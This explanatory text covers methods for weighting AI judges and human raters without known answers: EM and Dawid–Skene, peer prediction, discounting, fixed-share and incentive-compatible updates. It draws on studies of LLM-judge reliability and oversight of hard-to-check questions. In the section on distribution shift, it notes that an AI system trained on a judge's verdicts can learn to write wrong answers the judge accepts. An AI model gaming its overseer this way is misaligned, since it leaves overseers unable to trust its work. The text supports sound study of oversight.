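In the simplest version, there are two answers and judge i is right with probability p_i whichever is correct. If d_i = 2p_i − 1, two judges agree with probability

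(1 + d_i d_j) / 2

Suppose three judges answer 100 questions. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 of them, judges 1 and 3 on 66, and judges 2 and 3 on 62. Then d_1 d_2 is 0.48, d_1 d_3 is 0.32 and d_2 d_3 is 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d_1² = 0.64, so d_1 is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

But d_1 could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the organiser has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. In practice this often means trusting the majority. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of AI judges' reliability, uses the Dawid–Skene method and decides which way round the labels go by their agreement with majority votes.

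With more judges and some missing votes, no single set of accuracies will match all the agreement rates exactly. Dawid and Skene therefore used the *expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm*, which repeats two steps. It estimates the probability that each answer is correct from the current accuracy estimates, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the accuracies.

Take the same 100 questions and start by assuming that every judge is right 70% of the time. If all three agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 92.7%. If one dissents, the other two are right with a probability of 70%. The last column shows the probabilities that the algorithm eventually reaches:

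| Votes | Questions | Majority right, first round | Majority right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| Judge 1 dissents | 11 | 70% | 50.9% |
| Judge 2 dissents | 15 | 70% | 84.0% |
| Judge 3 dissents | 23 | 70% | 93.9% |

In the second step, judge 1's credit for each question is the probability that its vote was right. The credits add up to 51 × 0.927 + 11 × 0.30 + 38 × 0.70, or 77.2 out of 100. The same calculation gives 75.6 for judge 2 and 72.4 for judge 3. The next round gives slightly more weight to judge 1's votes and slightly less to judge 3's, which moves the estimated accuracies further apart. Over further rounds, they settle at 90%, 80% and 70%.

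The full method gives each judge a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. It therefore suits judges who accept nearly everything, but it requires estimating more numbers.

### Tests on language models

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, compared weights from agreement with weights from known answers. Nine small language models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, answered 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics. The researchers took eight answers from each model to every question and pooled the resulting distributions. They used half the questions to set the weights and the other half as the test, and averaged over ten splits:

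| Method | Uses known answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Equal averaging of distributions | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | Yes | 75.0% |
| Log-odds weights from known answers | Yes | 76.2% |
| Log-odds weights from agreement | No | 76.9% |

The gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. When Rozza and colleagues allowed for variation in both the questions and the fitted weights, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.6 to +2.0 points. The known-answer weights came from 780 questions, so weighting by agreement did about as well as weighting by quite a long track record.

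The models' accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%, so there was much to gain from weighting them. There would be less to gain with a panel of similar judges. Most of the panel's lead over the best single model came from mathematics, where that model was weaker than some others.

EM can also fail badly. When the researchers counted a model's eight answers as one piece of evidence instead of eight, 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels collapsed to an average accuracy of 15.8%. EM had rated every model as worse than chance and counted their votes against the answers they chose. Counting all eight answers prevented this when EM began from its usual starting point. With one answer per model, the full panel had a similar false solution that fitted the votes better than the sensible one did, so a good fit does not rule out a collapse. An organiser can often detect a collapse without known answers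 by checking how often the pooled verdict matches the most popular answer. On one split, the two matched on 17% of questions after a collapse and 67% otherwise.

In *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025), the Dawid–Skene method also beat majority voting on all three tasks, using panels of eight to ten small AI judges. The paper's own method lets a judge's skill depend on the question. When Rozza and colleagues tested that method on their multiple-choice questions, it scored only 49.6% with its standard setting. Using 250 known answers to choose the settings raised the score to 73.2%, so a method that can run without known answers may still need some for tuning.

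For comparisons between responses, *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each AI judge its own noise parameter β_k in the Bradley–Terry model, as in the earlier version for human raters. It fits the model to the judges' stated probabilities, without human labels. On a set of news summaries, ranking by the average of eight judges' probabilities gave a correlation of 0.45 with human rankings. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised the correlation to 0.49, and adding the judge parameters raised it to 0.51, so most of the gain came from fitting a single ranking.

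The estimated β_k, which is larger for less noisy judges, correlated at 0.72 with the judges' actual performance and at 0.90 with their logical consistency. (A judge is inconsistent if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.) Qian and colleagues argue that a consistent judge in the minority can therefore gain weight. But the model uses one set of scores for all the judges, so such a judge will get a low β_k unless its stated probabilities are extreme enough to move the shared scores towards its own ranking.

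### When judges agree because they share a mistake

The three judges in the worked example could also have produced the same votes if judge 3 were always right. Judge 1 agrees with judge 3 on 66 questions and judge 2 does on 62, so their accuracies would be 66% and 62%. On the 23 questions where judge 3 dissents, the other two would be making the same mistake. EM assumes that mistakes are independent, and the votes contain no evidence against this, so it would still give judge 3 the lowest accuracy.

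Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, nobody can tell when a consistent majority is biased and the minority that disagrees with it is correct. Running EM for longer or collecting more votes won't solve this. If most judges prefer long responses, the method will rate long responses as better. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that the usual measure of disagreement is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

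Rozza and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than independent errors would imply, by 10.3 points for models from the same family and 11.6 points for models from different families. The agreement-based weights still improved the verdicts, but the probabilities were far too high, averaging 99.1% when the panel was right 76.9% of the time. Adding a shared wrong answer to the statistical model made the verdicts slightly worse.

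*CARE* (2026) takes a similar approach and allows for hidden factors, such as length or formality, that affect all the judges at once. This can help if such a factor and quality leave different patterns in the scores. The organiser still has to decide which hidden factor is quality, and a few known answers may be the only reliable way to do it.

### A system that learns from its own verdicts

The retail-labelling system in Beskorovainyi (2026), *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, shows how a simple agreement score can fail. Annotators vote on whether a product name from a shop receipt belongs in a category such as milk or bread. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted verdict and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, but stays between 0 and 2.

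An annotator who agrees 90% of the time gains 0.08 per item on average and reaches the maximum after about 13 items. One who agrees 60% of the time gains 0.02 per item and reaches it after about 50, and from then on the two count equally.

An annotator's own vote also counts towards the verdict he is scored against. Suppose one annotator votes by tossing a coin, his two colleagues are each right 90% of the time, and all three votes have equal weight. He disagrees with the verdict only when his colleagues agree with each other, which happens 82% of the time, and his coin lands the other way. He therefore matches the verdict 59% of the time, and his weight tends to rise. Scoring him only against other people's votes would remove this advantage.

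Beskorovainyi simulated five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two who were usually wrong. With three votes per item, even the usually wrong annotators finished with a median weight of 1.9, and weighting did no better than a majority vote. With seven votes, weighting beat a majority vote by about two points. The Dawid–Skene method recovered six to seven points more of the correct labels than a majority vote, and classifiers based on character sequences improved by 1.2 to 1.8 points when trained on its labels. However, the simulated annotators made independent mistakes, as the Dawid–Skene method assumes.

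In the working system, a classifier that passes a quality check joins the annotators as another voter. It then helps choose the labels for its own retraining and set the annotators' weights, so it can reinforce its own errors. Beskorovainyi suggests limiting the classifier's weight and reserving some items for people to label, but has tested neither.

### Who weights the weighers

An organiser could avoid circular scoring by having a separate person assess the overseers, but that person also makes mistakes. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, study this problem with academic peer review in mind. In their model, a *weigher* who is right with probability v sees only how often each voter agrees with him. If their errors are independent, a voter with accuracy p appears to have an accuracy of

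v p + (1 − v)(1 − p)

Any weigher who is right more than half the time will rank the voters correctly. In one example, five voters have accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The best rule is to follow the last voter alone, which is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote is right 82% of the time. Weights set by a weigher who is only 60% accurate would give the right answer 89.8% of the time. But a weigher who is wrong more than half the time would give negative weights to good voters.

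The model assumes that the weigher knows the agreement rates exactly, but a poor weigher needs a very long record to learn them. The 60% weigher agrees with the 90% voter on 58% of items and with a 60% voter on 52%. By the earlier standard for comparing two judges, this weigher needs about 1,075 items to tell the two voters apart. A weigher who is right 90% of the time would need about 53, and an organiser with the true answers about 29. Cheap labels from a weak reference can therefore cost more in total than a smaller number of expert labels.

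Abramowitz and colleagues also simulated groups of five and 11 people to see whether one member should stop voting and become the weigher. When everyone was better than chance but real expertise was rare, the switch always helped. When accuracies were spread evenly over a range, losing the voter usually lowered the group's accuracy more than the weights raised it. Adding a second weigher rarely helped.

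### Scores from other people's reports

*Surrogate scoring* corrects for a reference whose error rate the organiser knows. Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed it to estimate what a proper scoring rule would have given if the true answer were available. If the reference is wrong with probability e, whichever answer is correct, the corrected score is

[(1 − e) × score if the reference is right − e × score if it is wrong] / (1 − 2e)

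If e = 0.2 and a correct vote is worth one point, a vote that matches the reference scores 1.33 and one that doesn't scores −0.33. A judge who is right 70% of the time will match the reference 62% of the time, so their expected score is 0.62 × 1.33 − 0.38 × 0.33 = 0.70, the same as their true accuracy. The correction adds noise, however. After 20 items the standard error is 0.18, compared with 0.10 if the reference were always right, so the organiser needs about three times as many items for the same precision.

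The reference can be another rater, whose error rate is estimated from how often several raters agree. But surrogate scoring also assumes that the judge and the reference err independently. If the reference is right 80% of the time, a judge that copies it is also right 80% of the time, but surrogate scoring would estimate the judge's accuracy at 133% because the two always match.

*Peer prediction* rewards a rater for a report that helps to predict another rater's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for questions whose answers may never become known. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time and the correct answer is A half the time. If the first rater thinks the answer is A, there is a 68% chance that the second will report A. The organiser therefore turns the first rater's report into a forecast that the second has a 68% chance of matching it,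 and gives the first rater the forecast's log score. His expected score is −0.63 if he reports honestly and −0.90 if he reports the opposite.

To set the forecast, the organiser has to know how accurate the raters are and how common each answer is. A rater also gains from honesty only if the other rater is honest. If both always report A, each scores −0.39, which is higher than they would score by reading the questions and answering honestly. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested scoring two raters by how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions match. Honest raters then score 0.68 − 0.50, or 0.18, and raters who always report A score zero. Neither method rewards a rater for seeing a mistake that everyone else misses.

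A third approach can find the right answer when most people are wrong. Dražen Prelec and colleagues asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. If 65% of people answer yes but on average they expect 75% to do so, the method picks no. It assumes that people who know the right answer also know that many others will get it wrong. Rozza and colleagues tested a version for language models that calculates the predictions from past agreement. It was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for their own method using one answer per model.

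### Answers that arrive late

Some answers become known only after the organiser has used the verdict. A forecast may take a year to settle, and a flaw in a program may appear months after a judge approved it. Until then, the organiser has to weight new verdicts using an old record.

Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich showed in 2002 how to keep a regret guarantee despite the delay. If the organiser asks 20 more questions before each answer arrives, he can assign the questions in rotation to 21 series, each with its own weights. Every answer then arrives before the next question in its series. With 100 forecasters, the market rule limits the regret in each series to ln(100), or about 4.6, so the total is at most about 97. Over 1,000 questions, that is at most about 0.1 per question, compared with less than 0.005 without the delay. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but the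 method requires a fixed delay and makes poor use of the record because answers in one series don't affect the weights in the other 20.

A delay that depends on the answer can do more damage. Suppose the organiser asks whether each of 100 events will happen within a year, and 30 of them will. After six months, perhaps 15 have happened, and the other 85 are unsettled because they still have time to happen. A forecaster who gave every event a probability of 0.9 now looks much better than one who correctly gave 0.3, and the market rule would give the first forecaster 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, times as much weight as the second. To avoid this, the organiser can wait until the year is over and score all 100 forecasts together.

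## When past accuracy stops predicting future accuracy

An organiser who waits a year for answers has a record that is already a year old. By then the questions may have changed, the overseer may have become better or worse, and the AI system under review may have learned to produce answers that the overseer misjudges. Statisticians call such changes *distribution shift*.

### What can change

A judge who does well on one set of questions may do badly on another. When Yang and colleagues tested AI judges on four datasets, no judge was best on all four. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, with 90.0% of its verdicts right, but MiniMax-M2.7 led on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro led on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Giving judges separate weights for each subject solves this problem only if the organiser has questions with known answers in the new subject.

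The overseer can also change. People get tired or learn from feedback. An AI judge changes when its developer replaces the model, and the new model isn't always better. The largest Qwen3 judge that Yang and colleagues tested scored 67.8% on LLMBar, compared with 46.3% for the smallest, but on PandaLM the largest scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. Successive releases of the MiniMax model showed no reliable improvement on any dataset.

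Finally, the system that produces the answers can change, often because its developer trained it on the overseer's verdicts. For the earlier judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an acceptance adds 0.81 to the log-odds. If the system learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 80% of the time, an acceptance should add only 0.12. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs became less accurate in this way. Even without such training, a judge's accuracy depends on which system's answers it sees. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a model's response to a malicious prompt is harmful, and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model.

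### Whether good forecasters stay good

The best evidence that accuracy lasts comes from people who forecast world events. Between 2011 and 2015, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence agency. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that superforecasters consistently outperform their peers, and gives this as a reason to look for similarly exceptional persuaders. Tetlock reported that about 70% of one year's superforecasters were still in the top 2% the next year, compared with the 2% expected by luck. But the project also put superforecasters in teams together, which improved their forecasts, so individual skill explains only part of their continuing lead.

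Selecting the forecasters with the best records doesn't always improve accuracy, even when their skill lasts. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public questions, one comparison covered about 1,000 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. Groups of 5 to 30 people with the best past scores were much more accurate than random groups of the same size, but they never clearly beat the median of everyone. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, they did worse on average than everyone else combined. Removing the people with the worst scores also made the median slightly less accurate. One likely reason is that a large crowd updates its forecasts more often, so its median is more up to date.

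Metaculus also publishes a weighted forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records and then pushes the result towards 0 or 1. In early 2023 its average squared error across all questions was 0.120, only slightly better than the median's 0.126. That year Metaculus also examined its record on questions about AI:

| AI questions | Number | Median forecast | Weighted forecast | Uninformed forecast |
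|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| Numerical | 88 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

Lower scores are better in both rows. The score for numerical questions averages the squared errors of all the yes-or-no forecasts that a numerical forecast implies, such as whether the answer will be below 10 or below 20. The weighted forecast was better on yes-or-no questions and worse on numerical ones. The effect of the weights can't be isolated from either result, because the weighted forecast is also more extreme. On some of the numerical questions with the worst scores, the median was already overconfident, and making it more extreme increased the error.

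A good general record may also be a poor guide to forecasts about AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI models would score on several benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters underestimated the scores by more than any other group did. A year later, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

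A larger tournament, held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, had a similar result. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated AI progress, and the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. Giving the superforecasters extra weight for their track records would have made the pooled forecasts about AI worse.

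Overseers are also hard to compare when they earned their track records at different times. The institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, a response from the company Good Judgment, points out that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound because a fair comparison needs both groups to answer the same questions at the same time.

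### Questions that nobody can check

Distribution shift is especially difficult for AI oversight because the questions with known answers are mainly ones that people can check. The organiser needs the overseers' verdicts on long proofs, large programs and research plans that no one has time to verify, so he can't measure how accurate the overseers are on them.

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the checkable questions but only 55% of the others. Its record, which covers only the checkable questions, gives it a log-odds weight of 2.20. The right weight for the other questions is 0.20, but no one could tell that from the record.

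*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method can reliably estimate a judge's accuracy on new questions from its past record without further assumptions. The proof compares two possible worlds in which the old answers, the new questions and the judge's verdicts are identical. The new verdicts are right 25% of the time in one world and 75% in the other. Any method has to give the same estimate in both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. An organiser using log-odds weights should give the judge a weight of −1.10 in the first world and +1.10 in the second, so he couldn't tell whether to count the judge's votes or reverse them.

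They also tested how well corrections for overconfidence carry over from one kind of question to another. Eight small AI judges gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, reading and programming. Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction in one domain and tested it in another, making 448 transfers. *Platt scaling* works like temperature scaling but also adds a constant to the log-odds. Before correction, the average squared error was 0.414:

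| Correction | Average change in squared error | Transfers that increased the error |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from the other seven domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 answers in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen answers from the same domain worked better than 24 from another domain. But the best average error in the table is 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The judges' probabilities were so overconfident that almost any correction towards 50% would have helped. For four larger judges, whose initial error was 0.299, Platt scaling fitted on another domain increased the error in 55% of transfers. Answers from the same domain still worked better when a different model wrote the responses.

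A change in the share of right answers was only weakly related to the failure of a correction, so it would give the organiser little warning. The correlation was 0.25 with the first model's responses and 0.09 with the second's, and neither was clearly different from zero. Measuring that change also requires answers from the new domain, which the organiser could use to fit a new correction instead.

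Another approach is to look for signs of error inside the judge with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) trained probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. The probes became less accurate in all six transfers, and in five of the six the judge's own stated probability was a better guide. The two sets also used different numerical precision and length limits, so the change in problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

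Some warning signs do carry over to a new benchmark. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained probes to predict when a judge would change its verdict if the two responses swapped places. Without retraining, the probes still worked on a second benchmark. Given one comparison where the verdict changed and one where it didn't, they ranked the first as riskier 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. But a judge can keep the same wrong verdict in both orders, so the probes don't measure accuracy.

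The organiser therefore still needs some answers to the hard questions. He could pay experts to spend several days on each question in a small random sample, or wait to see which programs fail. Sixteen answers are enough for a rough correction but, as the last section showed, too few to rank similar judges.

### How long an old lead lasts

Even when new answers arrive, market-style weights can be very slow to respond. Suppose judge A gives every event a probability of 0.61 and judge B gives every event 0.39. Over the first 500 items, 61% of the events happen, so A's log score is better by about 0.1 per item. A's weight grows to about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times B's. Then the questions change and only 39% of the events happen. B now scores better by about 0.1 per item, but A keeps the larger weight for another 500 items, until their total scores are equal.

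The regret bound still holds, because it compares the pool with the best single judge over all 1,000 items, and both judges end with the same total. But following A for the first half and B for the second would have given a log loss about 50 points lower.

Log-odds weights based on a judge's lifetime accuracy also change slowly. A judge that is right on 90% of its first 500 items and 60% of the next 500 has a lifetime accuracy of 75%, which gives it a weight of 1.10. Its current accuracy of 60% would give it a weight of only 0.41.

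### Discounting old results

The simplest remedy is to count old items less. If s_i(t) is judge i's log score on the latest item, the organiser can replace the total score with

S_i = s_i(t) + γ s_i(t − 1) + γ² s_i(t − 2) + …

and make each weight proportional to e^(S_i). The discount γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, an item counts half as much after 69 further items. A's lead over B then levels off at 10 points, or 22,000 to 1, and B overtakes A about 69 items after the change. At γ = 0.96, the lead levels off at 12 to 1 and B needs only 17 items.

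Faster recovery means relying on a shorter record. If the organiser discounts a judge's past right and wrong answers by the same factor γ, the record never becomes more informative than (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted items. The limit is 199 items at γ = 0.99 and 49 at γ = 0.96. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy never falls below 3.2 percentage points at γ = 0.99 or 6.5 at γ = 0.96, however many items the organiser scores.

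An organiser can also discount a record all at once when a developer releases a new version of a judge. Suppose the old version was right on 400 of 500 items, and the organiser counts that as 16 out of 20. If the new version gets 12 of its first 20 items right, the combined record is 28 right and 12 wrong. Adding one success and one failure gives a weight of log(29/13), or 0.80. Keeping the whole old record would have given a weight of 1.33.

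### Fractional Kelly betting

Traders who want to take less risk often stake only a fixed fraction λ of what the Kelly rule recommends. For a trader with belief p who faces a price m below it, the stake is

λ(p − m)/(1 − m)

As Beygelzimer and colleagues show, this is the full Kelly stake for someone whose belief is λp + (1 − λ)m, partway between the trader's own belief and the price. Without a market, a designer can get the same effect by multiplying each judge's weight by

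1 − λ + λ × (judge's probability for the outcome)/(pool's probability for the outcome)

A judge can then lose at most a fraction λ of its weight on any one item. With λ = 0.2, even a judge that gave the actual outcome a probability of zero keeps 80% of its weight.

The rule also helps judges who have fallen behind. If A and B start with equal weights and λ = 0.2, A typically outweighs B by about 50 to 1 after the first 500 items, and B overtakes A roughly 130 items after the questions change. But good judges gain weight slowly. After the first 50 items, A has only 2.3 times B's weight, compared with about 150 times under the full Kelly rule.

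Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders who all used λ = 0.2. The price stayed more volatile than the event's overall frequency and closely followed a discounted frequency with γ = 0.96. They chose that γ by hand to fit the simulation, so it doesn't give a general way to convert λ to γ.

### The fixed-share rule

A third method gives every judge a small amount of weight after each item, so that none falls too far behind. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced this *fixed-share rule* for situations in which the best forecaster changes over time. With n judges, the organiser first makes the usual market update:

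v_i = w_i p_i / (w_1 p_1 + … + w_n p_n)

Here p_i is the probability that judge i gave to the correct answer. He then takes a share α of the total weight and divides it equally:

new w_i = (1 − α) v_i + α/n

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that α = 0 gives the ordinary market rule and α = 1 gives equal weights on every item. Values in between combine the two.

With ten judges and α = 1%, no judge's weight can fall below 0.001. A judge who becomes better than the leader by 0.1 per item therefore starts at most a factor of 1,000 behind, and catches up within ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 items. Catching up often takes fewer items. For example, if the old leader was better than each of the other nine by 0.1 per item, its weight settles at about 91%, and a new best judge with the same advantage overtakes it after about 40 items.

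The usual benchmark for this rule, which *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes, divides the record into segments and follows the best judge in each, chosen in hindsight. For T items and k changes of judge, the rule's extra log loss is at most

ln n + k ln(n/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term is the loss from not knowing the best judge at the start, the second is the loss from each change of best judge, and the third is the loss from sharing weight when nothing changes. With ten judges, 1,000 items, one change and α = 1%, the total is about 19. In the example with a lead of 0.1 per item, the market rule would lose about 52 against the same benchmark. But if the best judge never changes, the limit is about 12 for fixed share and 2.3 for the market rule.

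Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune α automatically, so the organiser doesn't have to guess it. The tuning adds as much loss as estimating the bias of a coin, which is roughly half the logarithm of the number of items, or about 3.5 points after 1,000. However, the method needs more memory as the record grows.

Discounting, fractional Kelly betting and fixed share all depend on new questions with known answers. If the organiser knows the answer to only one question in 50, a recovery that takes 70 scored questions takes 3,500 questions in total. None of the three methods responds to a change in accuracy that affects only questions nobody can check.

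### Predicting reliability item by item

An organiser can try to use the question and answer to predict how reliable a judge will be, rather than wait for the judge's record to get worse. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, with ten AI judges. They tested it on summaries and on answers that a language model wrote using retrieved documents.

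For each judge and type of rating, they trained a separate model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human's. The predictors used features such as length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system picks the K judges with the highest predicted reliabilities r_i and averages their scores with the weights

w_i = r_i / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K)

These weights are fairly even. Two judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 get 60% and 40% of the weight, while log-odds weights would give them 84% and 16%. Much of the system's effect therefore probably comes from choosing which judges to include.

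When judges checked whether answers stuck to the retrieved documents, all of them did worse on long answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash declined much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system learned to choose Gemini 2.0 Flash less often for long answers. A single track record made up mostly of short answers would have overstated how well it judged long ones.

On this task, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores, where 1 means the same order. A plain average of all ten judges reached 0.58, the best single judge 0.63 and fixed regression weights 0.65. Choosing judges for each item therefore improved on fixed weights by only 0.03. When judges rated summaries for completeness, a plain average of the best four or five judges reached 0.48, slightly better than the system at any jury size in the same comparison.

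The predictors can also fail on new material, because they learned what length or topic implies from old examples. Li and colleagues tested this by leaving one data source out of training at a time:

| Task and omitted source | Jury-on-Demand | Plain average | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Relevance, HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relevance, MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
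| Accuracy of summaries, DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of summaries, SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of summaries, TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy of summaries, UniSummEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The system beat a plain average on six of the seven omitted sources but did worse than one on SummEval. An organiser could not have predicted the SummEval result without human scores from that source. All seven sources contain ordinary summaries and answers that people can check, so the test gives little evidence about material too difficult for human raters.

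An organiser can also use item-by-item predictions to decide which verdicts need a human check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* estimates the risk that a panel's majority verdict is wrong, without using known answers. The risk score rises when the judges are unsure, when a judge's probabilities don't fit the pattern of the other judges' votes, and when rewording the rubric or reordering the responses changes their verdicts. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the majority was wrong 23% of the time overall but only 6% of the time on the half of the items with the lowest risk scores. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the figures were 34% and 20%.

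Sending the riskiest items to people would also provide new known answers for scoring the judges. But these items would be harder than average, so the organiser should also score judges on a separate random sample. Otherwise, the judges' records would understate their accuracy on ordinary questions and leave out items that the whole panel confidently got wrong.

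## Raters who act to gain or exploit weight

Raters can also make their track records misleading on purpose. When weight brings pay, status or influence over how an AI system behaves, raters have a reason to report whatever earns them more weight, and a rater who already has a lot of weight can misuse it.

Human forecasters already face such incentives. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, an American website that combined election polls into a forecast. The site weighted pollsters partly by their past performance and published its ratings of them, so a pollster with a low rating could lose business.

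### Why a proper scoring rule isn't enough

An update rule is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by reporting their true belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers studied experts who want as much weight as possible after the next question. Suppose the organiser multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is below one half. If the loss is squared error, which is a proper score, experts maximise their expected weight by reporting honestly.

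Absolute error rewards exaggeration, so an expert's best report is always 0 or 1. In the paper's example, one expert believes an event has a probability of 0.49 and the other is certain it will happen. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the pool is tied, although their average belief is 0.745. At the time, FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

A different weight update can make experts report honestly under absolute error, but it weakens the guarantee on the pool's own error. With honest experts, a pool that always picks one of the two outcomes can keep its total error to about twice the best expert's over a long series of questions. The best incentive-compatible rule that Roughgarden and Schrijvers found for such a pool guarantees only 3.4 times the best expert's error, and they prove that no incentive-compatible rule for such a pool can achieve a factor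 of two.

The market rule has a different weakness. Its log score is proper, but an expert's weight depends on the exponential of his total score. Suppose the pool gives an event a probability of 0.5, and an expert with very little weight believes it is 0.6. If he reports 0.6, his weight grows by 20% if the event happens and shrinks by 20% if it doesn't, so he expects to gain 4%. If he reports 1, his weight doubles if the event happens and falls to zero if it doesn't, so he expects to gain 20%. He is like the bettor in the section on markets who stakes everything on each favourable offer. Honest reporting is best for him only if he cares about the logarithm of his weight, as a Kelly bettor does. Setting a minimum probability or using fractional Kelly betting limits his losses, but an expert who wants to maximize his expected weight still does best by exaggerating.

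### When raters want a larger share

Squared error with the simple update makes experts honest only if they care about their absolute weight. But an expert's influence on a pooled verdict depends on their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that, because of this difference, experts can sometimes gain more influence by misreporting than by being honest.

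Suppose three experts start with equal weight and η is 0.5. One believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, and if it doesn't, they lose nothing. If the first expert reports honestly, he keeps 0.875 of his weight either way, which gives him 47% of the total if the event happens and 30% if it doesn't. Extra weight adds more to his share when the other two have lost weight, so he does best by reporting slightly more than 0.5, about 0.533. This raises his expected share only from 38.55% to 38.57%.

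The temptation can be stronger when raters only pick A or B. Suppose the same three start with equal weight, a wrong pick halves a rater's weight, and the other two have picked A. If the third also picks A, his share of the weight stays at one third whatever the answer. If he picks B, his share rises to one half when B is right and falls to one fifth when A is right. His expected share is therefore higher if he picks B, unless he thinks A has at least a 56% chance of being right. If he gives A a 54% chance, for example, he would gain by picking B even though he thinks A is more likely to be right.

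Freeman and colleagues remove the temptation with a rule called Weighted-Score Update. They start from an earlier betting scheme in which each expert stakes some money and gets back

stake × (1 − his loss + average loss)

where the average counts each expert in proportion to his stake. The payments add up to the stakes, so the scheme needs no outside money. Now treat shares of weight as the money. If experts staked their whole share every time, one bad answer could cost an expert nearly everything, so each stakes only a fraction η and keeps the rest. With π_i for expert i's share, the update is

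new π_i = π_i × [1 − η(loss_i − average loss)]

The shares still add up to 1 because gains and losses relative to the average cancel out, so the organiser doesn't have to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. That division had given the expert a reason to misreport.

To prove that honesty is best, separate the expert's own loss from the average:

new π_i = π_i × [1 − η(1 − π_i) loss_i + η × (sum of π_j loss_j over the other experts)]

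The expert can't affect the last term, and his report doesn't change the number that multiplies his own loss. He therefore maximises his expected share by minimising his expected loss, and with a proper scoring rule he does that by reporting what he believes. The table applies both rules to the first example:

| Rule | Report | Share if the event happens | Share if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
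| Simple update | 0.500 | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.55% |
| Simple update | 0.533 | 47.12% | 30.02% | 38.57% |
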